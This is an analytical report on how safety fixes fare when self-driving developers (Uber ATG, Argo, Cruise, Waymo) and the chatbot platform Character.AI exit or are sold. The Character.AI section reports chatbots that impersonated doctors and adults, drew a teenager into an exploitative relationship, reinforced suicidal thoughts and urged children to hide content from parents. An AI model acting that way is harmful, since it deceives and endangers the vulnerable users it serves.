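ATG replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company was testing its own fix against a crash whose details it already knew.

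ATG's return to the road is even weaker evidence. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, ATG's road testing was still limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. ATG had added the braking delay because of false alarms, and it said that removing the delay had not increased them at that speed. But its cars had driven at up to 45 mph in Tempe, so the road testing did not yet show that the fix worked under the conditions in which it had been needed.

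The last change in the table, a safety management system, was by far the slowest. Such a system sets out how a whole company identifies risks, decides what to do about them and checks that its measures work. Airlines have used them for years. ATG hired a specialist who had set one up for a previous employer, and in May 2019 it told the NTSB that it expected full implementation to take four to five years. Uber sold ATG 19 months later. A company can correct software much faster than it can change how it makes decisions, so an exit is more likely to interrupt changes to how it makes decisions than software fixes.

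ATG did at least begin to publish safety documents. It sent a first safety report to the federal regulator in November 2018 and replaced it in August 2020 with what its head of safety, Nat Beuse, called a "complete update". Claims Journal (2020) described the new report as Uber's first major attempt to answer its critics since the NTSB's findings. Uber also announced an independent advisory board and released a safety case framework, which it promised to open to peer review. Such a framework sets out the claims a developer must support before calling its vehicles acceptably safe and the kinds of evidence required, but not the evidence itself. Uber agreed to sell the unit within four months of publishing the framework.

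### The sale to Aurora

Aurora took over ATG's staff and technology, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber wanted driverless cars on its ride-hailing network without the cost of developing them.

The transfer of lessons is easiest to follow through Beuse, who led safety at ATG and then, after the sale, at Aurora. Before ATG he had spent nearly twenty years in government, most recently running federal research on vehicle safety. Aurora published its own framework in August 2021, a year after ATG published one. ATG was no longer operating when Beuse (2022), in *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles*, told a congressional subcommittee that Aurora was the only company "currently operating" in the industry to have shared such a framework publicly.

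The top claim in Aurora's framework is that its driving system is acceptably safe on public roads. Under it are five principles: the vehicle must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. ATG had organised its 2018 safety report around the same five principles, under the same names. The chapters of Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) still follow them in that order. Beuse also described Aurora's process for any employee to report safety concerns and its board of outside safety advisers. ATG had introduced both measures after the crash.

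So ATG's method survived the sale, but it is harder to tell whether its engineering lessons did. Aurora was already developing its own software, the Aurora Driver, when it bought ATG. ATG's fix would protect nobody in future unless Aurora's engineers checked the Aurora Driver for a similar fault. They could ask ATG's engineers and read the NTSB's report, but a safety framework is not detailed enough to show whether they checked.

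Aurora also shifted its priority to trucks after the sale, and in 2025 it began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston. ATG's lessons about pedestrians on city streets at night still matter when a truck leaves a depot, but for most of the journey they are less useful than they would have been for a taxi.

Aurora was more cautious than ATG had been in Tempe in that it committed not to launch driverless operations until it had "closed" its safety case, meaning that it had evidence for the claims in the case. This commitment comes close to what critics of iterative deployment ask for, though Aurora still judges when its own case is complete. Aurora put the case for its Dallas to Houston route at 97% closed at the end of October 2024. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024 and found its approach thorough, according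 to Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora’s High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety* (2024), which reads like a press release. Such an audit examines how a company manages safety and does not test how its trucks drive.

Uber has since returned to driverless-car safety as a customer. Uber (2025) sets out guidelines for partners that supply driverless cars, covering the driving system, fault handling, passenger safety and what a vehicle does after a collision. Uber can ask a good deal of these suppliers because it controls access to millions of riders. But it let go of most of the people who had learned these lessons, and guidelines do not enable it to repair a partner's software.

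### What became of the recommendations

After the Tempe investigation, the NTSB made six recommendations. One asked ATG to complete its safety management system (H-19-52). Two asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads and to evaluate those assessments (H-19-47 and H-19-48). The others concerned Arizona and the states generally. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes a grade for each response.

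In a June 2021 interview with the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, the interviewer noted that the board had recently closed its recommendation to ATG as "Exceeds Recommended Action" (Aurora, 2021). Sumwalt called this rare, saying that only five other highway recommendations had earned the grade since 2010. He credited ATG with working openly with regulators to learn from its mistakes, setting up a safety management system and promoting such systems across the industry.

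The date is less clear. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives 26 April 2024, almost three years after that interview. But the NTSB's March 2023 list of automated-vehicle recommendations that still required action included the ones from Tempe to NHTSA and Arizona and omitted the one to ATG (NTSB, 2023). The earlier date is therefore more likely, and "2024" may be a slip for 2021.

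If so, the board closed the recommendation about two years after ATG had said the work would take four or five years, and when ATG no longer existed as a separate organisation. ATG may have worked faster than it expected, or the board may have been satisfied with a system that was running but unfinished and that ATG's successor meant to continue. Sumwalt's phrase, "standing up" a system, fits either reading. Aurora had just bought ATG, so it was hardly a neutral publisher, but Sumwalt was speaking for himself and had led the board when it severely criticised ATG in 2019.

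NHTSA did much less, although it was not at risk of closing. The NTSB (2019) asked it to reply within 90 days. In March 2020 NHTSA (2020) replied that developers had not agreed on how to judge such reports from a safety perspective. It considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest approach for now, and asked the board to classify its response as acceptable. By February 2021 the NTSB (2021) had classified it as unacceptable. NHTSA believed that companies carried out rigorous safety analysis before using public roads, which the board thought "probably unrealistic" after the Tempe crash. Both recommendations were still classified as unacceptable in March 2023. The board's undated web page shows closing dates for several other recommendations but none for these.

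NHTSA had a point about the lack of agreed measures, and from June 2021 it required developers to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But those reports come after the harm, whereas the self-assessments would have shown the regulator before testing began whether a company had someone watching its operators. The NTSB had also criticised Arizona's supervision, and in 2023 it was still waiting for the state's response on requiring developers to submit a safety plan before testing.

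After ATG was sold, its reforms depended on its buyer. The NTSB had clearly identified the need for a rule requiring every company to show how it manages risk, and had told the right agency. Such a rule would also have applied to ATG's competitors and to companies founded after ATG was gone.

### Argo AI

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander, two veterans of driverless-car research, founded Argo AI in Pittsburgh in 2016. Ford promised it $1 billion the following year, and Volkswagen later invested on a similar scale. By October 2022 Argo had more than 2,000 employees.

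Argo closed for commercial reasons. Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that profitable, fully driverless vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford preferred to spend its money on driver assistance, which it could sell sooner and which keeps a person responsible for the car at least part of the time. It wrote off $2.7 billion on its investment. Volkswagen said it would stop investing in Argo and work with other partners, focusing its spending on technology that could reach customers sooner.

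The decision came just as Argo was reaching the stage where a developer should learn most from deployment. In May 2022 it had begun to run cars in Miami and Austin with nobody behind the wheel, though the passengers were Argo's employees and its services for the public still had safety operators on board. It had also appointed a council of outside experts to advise it on safety. The driverless phase lasted about five months. In the simple model, where a defect takes 12 months on average to discover, a developer would have only a 34% chance of finding it in five months. Argo's engineers may have learned a great deal, but they had little time to find rare faults.

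No company bought the whole of Argo. Ford hired about 550 people, most of them from Argo, for a new subsidiary called Latitude AI, which develops driver assistance. Volkswagen hired others and kept developing its driverless van, but switched to Mobileye's driving system. Salesky and Rander went on to found Stack AV, which develops driverless trucks. Many other employees had to look for work elsewhere.

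Argo left some useful material publicly available. Researchers can still download Argoverse, its large collections of recorded and labelled street scenes, for non-commercial work. Argo also published a voluntary safety report and, with the League of American Bicyclists, guidelines on how driverless cars should behave around cyclists. Other developers can follow those guidelines without hiring anyone from Argo.

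None of this explains how Argo decided that its cars were ready to drive without a person on board. To check that decision, an outsider would need Argo's safety case, test results and records of near misses. According to Beuse, Aurora was the only operating company that had published even the framework of a safety case by February 2022, when Argo was still operating. Any records Volkswagen kept also became less useful when it changed supplier, because the behavior of Argo's software in a van in Austin is limited evidence of how Mobileye's behaves in the same van.

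### What people can take with them

People often say that when a developer closes, its lessons will survive because its engineers will take them to their next jobs. ATG is good evidence for this. It built its safety management system with people from aviation, and when Uber sold ATG, its head of safety took the approach to Aurora. Such methods transfer well because an experienced person can explain them from memory and adapt them to a new employer.

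An engineer who changes jobs may remember that reclassifying an object used to erase its history, but not the thousands of recorded situations in which the software went wrong, or the settings that fixed it. Those are in logs, test suites and code, which belong to the company. Taking them to a new employer can lead to a lawsuit. Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. The dispute was mainly about sensor designs, but a collection of records of near misses can also be a trade secret.

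Some knowledge also belongs to a group more than to any one member. The NTSB defines a safety culture partly by an organisation's shared values and habits. A safety manager who moves alone to a company where nobody reports concerns will have to rebuild that culture. Knowledge can fail to spread even within one company, as ATG's did before the crash.

Selling a developer whole avoids many of these difficulties. The buyer acquires the files lawfully, along with people who can explain them, and a regulator has someone to contact about unfinished work. When owners split a developer up, the people who understood a fault may end up at one company and the records of it at another. Argo's former employees could take their general skills to Stack AV or any other company, but they needed permission to take Argo's data.

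Two cases are too few to show how much the form of the exit matters. ATG had been through a fatal crash and a public investigation, so it had more reason than Argo to write its lessons down, and it had more than two years to do it. The new owner's plans may have mattered as much as whether the company was sold whole. Aurora wanted to build driverless vehicles and needed to know how to show that they were safe. Ford wanted driver assistance, as General Motors did when it later closed Cruise's taxi business, so it had no immediate use for some of what Argo knew about operating an empty car. A buyer with the same plans might have let much of that knowledge lapse even if it had bought all of Argo.

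The best-preserved of these lessons is in a public record, so it doesn't depend on an owner or an employee to keep it. ATG gave its data to the NTSB, which published the sequence in which ATG's software lost track of the woman in Tempe. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. But such an investigation usually happens only after a serious accident. Argo's driverless cars never had one, so the records of any close calls in Miami and Austin are in private files, if anyone has kept them.

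## Cruise and Waymo: one developer closed, the other kept its funding

Cruise and Waymo went further than ATG or Argo by charging the public for rides in cars with nobody behind the wheel. General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise in 2016. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. One of its cars badly injured a woman in October 2023, and GM stopped funding the service 14 months later. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is still operating and still finding faults in its cars. Its record gives some idea of what Cruise might have done with more time and money, although the two companies differed in other ways.

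### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel looked into the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings to investigate the cause.

At about 9:30 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both crossed the junction. On the far side, a woman crossing against the pedestrian signal had walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. Cruise's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not predict that either would end up in the Cruise car's lane, and the car continued to speed up slightly.

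The Nissan carried the woman for 1.7 seconds and then threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her less than a second after she landed. By then the software was recognising her only intermittently. The car began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before the impact, too late to make much difference, and struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

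The software then made its worst mistake by treating the collision as a side impact. The woman was low on the ground in front of the car, and the laser sensors that helped to locate a collision detected little of her except a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after this kind of side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

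The software finally stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, not because it had recognised that someone was underneath. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

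Supporters of iterative deployment have this sort of failure in mind when they argue that tests cannot anticipate everything. Only an unusual chain of events exposed the fault, and Cruise counted the crash as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But checking the map might have revealed the mislabelled lane without any crash. Engineers could also have asked in advance what the car should do if it hit a person and could not determine where that person was.

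### Three weeks of incomplete disclosure

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day the company briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials in the meetings from seeing the dragging clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although it was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting.

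Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but the DMV did not receive a copy for another ten days. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, said it had no full account until 19 October. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended just before its car hit the woman, and kept showing it after it had the complete recording. The company was preoccupied with correcting early reports that its car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident.

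Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. It did find some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Cruise and GM paid for the investigation, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a fine, according to Claims Journal's *US Closes Safety Investigation of GM's Cruise Robotaxi Unit*.

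The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Within days Cruise paused its driverless service in every other market, and it later stopped its supervised and manually driven test cars. Its driverless cars had kept operating until late October with the fault that caused the dragging. A regulator that understood the fault on 3 October could have considered suspending the permits then.

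In December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face a penalty, and in January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. The sum was trivial for a company that cost GM $1.3 billion that year. Losing the permits mattered much more, because it ended the California service and delayed expansion elsewhere. By the time Cruise released the findings in January 2024, its chief executive and other senior managers, including safety and legal leaders, had left.

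Developers can also start to lose lessons from deployment well before they exit. Cruise laid off 24% of its staff on 14 December 2023, which made it harder to find out what had happened. Quinn Emanuel learned only afterwards that two remote operators in Arizona had been monitoring the car. One had seen and heard the impact, and the other had seen the car pulling over. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

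### Two repairs with very different evidence

NHTSA began an earlier inquiry into Cruise in December 2022, after three crashes in which other road users hit its cars from behind. Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA attributes its cars' sudden braking to software that could mispredict the path of someone following closely or react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead, and to sensors that could lose precision when the person following was very near.

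Cruise improved the software in a series of updates that ended on 13 May 2024, 17 months after the inquiry opened. It met NHTSA twice to demonstrate the results. NHTSA still asked for a recall in July, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and Cruise filed one on 9 August for all 1,194 of its robotaxis. Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary but filed it to resolve the inquiry, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The cars had already been repaired by then, so the recall only put the change on the public record.

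According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found ten crashes with four injuries. It closed the case partly because Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates. That data came from the company under investigation, and Cruise had no driverless service when the last updates arrived. But hard braking was common enough for Cruise to measure a change over a modest distance, even with a person at the wheel. There is much less evidence on crashes, since only about one report in 760 involved one.

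NHTSA opened its second inquiry on 16 October 2023, into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. On 2 November, a month after the San Francisco crash, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car still after it hit the woman, and promised to install the update before resuming driverless operations.

Cruise worked quickly, and by the simple model's definition it released a fix more than a year before its exit. But driverless service never resumed, so the fix never ran in the conditions Cruise had designed it for. As with ATG's replay of the Tempe crash, the best available evidence was that the new software would have handled an event the company's engineers had already studied. Outsiders could not examine the reasoning either, because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's report as confidential. Stanford CIS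 (2024), commenting on the findings, objected to Cruise's talk of restoring trust, pointing out that being trusted is different from being trustworthy.

If a crash of this kind happens once in five million miles, Cruise would have needed about 15 million miles of road testing without another to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. That is roughly three times as far as it had driven before the crash. A developer with a small fleet may close long before it can show that it has made a rare fault less frequent, though it can show this fairly soon for a common one.

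The second inquiry ended in January 2025. ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis* reports that NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports, 1,113 of which involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five cars had hit a pedestrian, injuring three people in total, though all five had tried to avoid the person. Cruise had called the October crash its first such injury, so the two counts must have used different periods or definitions.

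NHTSA gave two reasons for closing the inquiry. The recall was meant to correct what the car did after a collision, and Cruise had gone out of business, leaving none of its software on public roads. Only the shutdown fully removed the hazard, because NHTSA had asked whether the cars took enough care before they hit anyone, and the recall addressed only what they did afterwards. The agency kept the right to act again if circumstances changed.

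### General Motors stops paying

On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the service. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million. GM had once expected Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025.

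GM's decision surprised people outside the company. Mathews (2024) recalls in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that GM's executives had promised for more than a year that the robotaxis would return. GM did not name the crash among its reasons, but the crash had stopped the service for that whole period while the costs continued. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet but profits were still a long way off.

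GM closed Cruise as a change of business, while it could still pay its bills. It was not judgment-proof in any ordinary sense, and it could have funded another year of testing if it had expected the business to repay the cost. The survival of a product that loses money depends less on the parent's wealth than on how long the parent is willing to keep funding it.

GM kept more of Cruise together than Ford and Volkswagen had kept of Argo. Cruise had about 2,300 employees at the time, down from as many as 4,000. GM planned to merge Cruise's technical team with its own, buy out the remaining shareholders and finish the reorganisation in 2025, saving more than $1 billion a year. It would use Cruise's software, artificial intelligence work and sensor development in Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driver assistance system, which requires the driver to watch the road. Early in 2025 GM still intended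 to pursue driverless technology for later models.

GM ended up with the records and at least some of the people who could explain them. Some of the lessons are useful to it immediately, because driver-assistance systems also brake and have to predict what a car close behind will do. The lesson about what a car should do after running someone over is less useful to GM as long as a person in the driver's seat makes that decision. It will matter again if GM sells a car that drives without supervision, but by then the engineers who made the 2023 repair may have spent years on other work or left the company. The recall report at least describes the defect publicly, so rivals can check their own cars for it.

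### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has had much longer to learn. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

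Waymo did the analysis itself, and any such result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large over such a long distance, which is more than 50 times the five million miles Cruise had driven when its car dragged the woman in San Francisco.

If the figure is roughly right, it supports letting a developer keep its cars on the road while it repairs them, since passengers who cannot hail a Waymo may travel with a human driver who is more likely to crash. But the average is weak evidence about particular hazards. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed freeway lanes, so those incidents don't raise its injury count, however dangerous they were for the people working there. The figure also probably reflects mostly city driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and by late 2026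 it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The recalls Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026, for hazards found in use, are a better guide to how well it repairs faults.

| Recall filed | Fault | Cars | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The car stops for a school bus but may drive on too early | 3,067 | All cars had new software by mid-November 2025; NHTSA is asking whether it worked |
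| May 2026 | On faster roads, the car slows for a flooded lane but may not stop | About 3,800 | Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April; a final fix was still in development when it filed |
| June 2026 | The car may drive at speed into a freeway construction zone | 3,871 | Waymo kept cars off freeways until late July |
| November 2026 | The car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue | 4,488 | No final fix by 30 November; cars are off freeways again |
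| November 2026 | The car may misjudge hand signals from police at a junction | 4,488 | Waymo finished the update on 6 November, before it filed |

In the flooding and construction cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive before it had a software repair. Such restrictions are often the quickest fix. They work well for Waymo because it owns every affected car, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records for the flooding recall. Waymo doesn't have to persuade thousands of private owners to install an update or stay off the motorway.

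### The school buses

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Texas officials asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused, saying its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

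The Austin school district disagreed. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. The Robot Report notes that five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had issued updates to fix the problem. The NTSB is investigating two more incidents near Austin school buses, on 12 and 14 January 2026.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations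 may mean that a later change helped, but it is weak evidence that the violations have stopped, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

The Austin district seems to have been essential because it could count violations using a record independent of Waymo's. Without that record, people outside the company might have thought the December recall had resolved the problem.

### The construction zones

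Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones led to a recall in 2026 and then came back. In Phoenix, five of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The company stopped freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June. *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis Over Risk of Driving Into Freeway Construction* (Gil, 2026) quotes the recall report's explanation that the cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo had already told state and federal regulators about the problem.

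Freeway rides resumed in late July. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

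California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department said incursions into construction zones had recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May. According to Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*, the ban will last until Waymo gives the department enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

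Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets and, on 19 November, filed the two recalls that affect its whole fleet. It said the closed-lane incidents arose in unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of the month it was still working on the repair. Its city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

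The June repair may have fixed one cause and left another. Waymo has not published how far its cars drove on freeways before and after the repair, so outsiders cannot compare the rates. But the June recall cited 12 cars, and there were 11 incidents in 40 days that autumn, so there is no sign that the problem had become rare. Nearly six months after Waymo first took its cars off the freeways, taking them off again was the only measure certain to work.

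### What the funding bought

Waymo has had the money to try again after failures. It could lose its freeway business twice in a year and still pay engineers to work on the fault, partly because its city rides continued. Cruise lost its whole driverless service in California, paused the rest, and had little income while it prepared to return. Waymo has also operated long enough for others to discover that some of its repairs were inadequate.

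Cruise had its software update ready within a month of the crash, while Waymo's construction problem was still unsolved after six months. But when Waymo filed its school-bus recall, it too had an update in every car and was confident that it would work. If Waymo had closed that month, its recall would now seem as complete as Cruise's. An exit stops the collection of evidence when a repair tends to look best, before the repair has been tested on the road.

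The simple model of discovery and repair is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that every fix works the first time. If each attempt at a repair had a 50% chance of working, a developer would need two attempts on average. When the first attempt failed, the developer would also have to stay in business long enough to learn this from later incidents.

### Money or better technology

The comparison between Cruise and Waymo cannot establish that Waymo is safer because Alphabet kept funding it. Cruise was not short of money when its car dragged the woman. GM spent more than $10 billion on the company over about eight years, and the car still had the fault. A shortage of money can explain, at most, what happened after the crash.

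Waymo may have kept its funding because it had better software and better managers, which would also explain its safety record. A developer whose cars crash less keeps its permits, carries more passengers and gives its owner a better reason to keep funding it. If that is what happened, an extra $10 billion might not have made Cruise Waymo's equal. GM gave this explanation some support when it cited competition as a reason for leaving the robotaxi business.

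Money can also improve the technology by paying for engineers and for the miles of driving in which they find faults. The two effects probably reinforce each other, so two companies are too few to tell how much of Waymo's lead came from funding and how much from the quality it started with.

Candour with regulators may have mattered as well. Waymo told them about the construction problem and limited its own cars before the June recall, and the later ban did not cover its city service. Cruise left out the dragging, the most important fact about its crash, and lost all its driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The injury in Cruise's crash was also far more serious than anything that happened in the closed lanes, so the DMV might have suspended Cruise even after a full account. But Cruise might have kept its service, with the same car and budget, if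 its staff had described the dragging on the first morning.

Luck also played a part. Few cars ever have a pedestrian thrown in front of them, and Waymo might have driven five million miles, or 50 million, without facing the same situation. Chance doesn't explain the whole outcome, since Cruise's software made the car pull over and Cruise's staff chose what to tell the DMV. But the timing of a rare accident can determine which developer has to defend itself before its technology is ready.

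Cohn and Wardlaw dealt with a similar problem in their study of workplace injuries by looking for changes in cash that were unrelated to safety. GM's withdrawal does not qualify, because the crash helped cause it. Argo's closure is closer to qualifying, since it followed no serious accident, but it took Argo's cars off the road, so there is no later record to compare. A more useful case would be a developer that lost part of its funding for reasons unrelated to safety and kept driving. Researchers could then compare how long fault repairs took, and how often they held, before and after the cut.

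Waymo may provide a related test if it grows. Reports in October 2026 said it planned to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. The larger fleet would reveal rare faults sooner, but it would also have about five times as many chances each month to pass a school bus or enter a closed lane while Waymo was still working on the repair.

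## Character.AI: a chatbot platform sold in bankruptcy

Character.AI, a hosted chatbot service with more than 20 million monthly users, is being sold while people are still using it, whereas ATG, Argo and Cruise took their driverless cars off the road when they left the business. Users talk to artificial "characters", which may be cartoon heroes, celebrities or pretend therapists. The company behind the service filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and chose a buyer at an auction on 1 December. On 7 and 8 December, a court will consider whether to approve the sale.

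The bankruptcy sale is Character.AI's second exit, after its founders left for Google in 2024. Between the two exits, families sued over harm to their children, including deaths, and the company made its most important safety changes. A new owner may not keep those changes.

### The first exit: Google hires the founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired both of them back, along with about a fifth of the staff. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. It did not buy the company, which kept the app, its users and most of its employees.

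This was only a partial exit. The people who had built the company's language models left, and the company said it would make more use of other developers' models. But it still ran the service, and staff can fix many problems with a chatbot service without a new model, for example by removing a character, filtering its replies or keeping out users below a certain age. The deal probably hurt the company's ability to change its models' behavior more than its ability to restrict who used them.

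The company made its main changes for minors after the founders left, and the strongest restricted access instead of correcting the model. The changes also followed the first lawsuit over a child's death, which is probably the main reason for their timing, so it is hard to tell whether the founders' departure slowed them.

### Harms and fixes between the exits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn the boy into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. A Texas complaint in December 2024 named the company, both founders and Google, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

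Several states began investigating after the first death case, according to *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). They came to suspect problems well beyond one character. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists chatbots that posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to take illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents.

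The company responded in December 2024 by giving under-18s a separate, more restricted model. In November 2025 it stopped them from having open-ended conversations with characters. In 2026 it announced more help for users who express thoughts of self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way for users to block one another (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

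In January 2026, Character.AI also agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. The court dismissed Garcia's case that October. A settlement can compensate a family without fixing the product. Settling also ended the cases before a trial could publicly establish how the service had failed. There is no public account of what Character.AI's software did in these conversations comparable to the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash.

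The company ended open-ended chat for minors 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit and filed for bankruptcy 11 months after that. By the simple model's definition, the fix came before the second exit. It came late for many users, since the service had been open to the public since 2022.

There is little evidence of how well the fixes worked, and most of it comes from the company's opponents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the ban on open-ended chat applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover a feature called Stories. The company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, about a tenth of them with a declared age under 18. The states think the company also classified many children as adults because it did not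 check ages adequately between 2022 and 2025. A child who gave a false birth date would escape the ban unless a later age check identified them as a minor.

Pennsylvania's medical board went to court in May 2026, alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor. This suggests that the company had not fully dealt with impersonation by then, though the allegation may concern earlier conduct. The states also cited Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families and rated the service an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. A rating like this does not measure how much harm a given fix prevented. Outside testers could come closer to measuring this by opening accounts as a child would and recording how many reach an open-ended chat.

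The company filed for bankruptcy before reaching an agreement with the states over these problems. The filing interrupted talks that might have made some of the company's voluntary measures legally binding. Only one attorney general, Kentucky's, had sued. That complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, names both founders as defendants alongside the company.

### The second exit: the staff go to Disney

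Character.AI told the court that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It cited high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. In the simple model, discovering a serious defect can make a developer exit sooner, and something like that probably happened here. But losses of around $100 million a year might have ended the company without any lawsuits.

Some of Character.AI's managers left before the filing. Karandeep Anand, who was chief executive when the company ended open-ended chat for minors, had joined Disney by September as its first chief technology officer. Character.AI described morale as extremely low and its team as close to leaving as a group, according to *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg.

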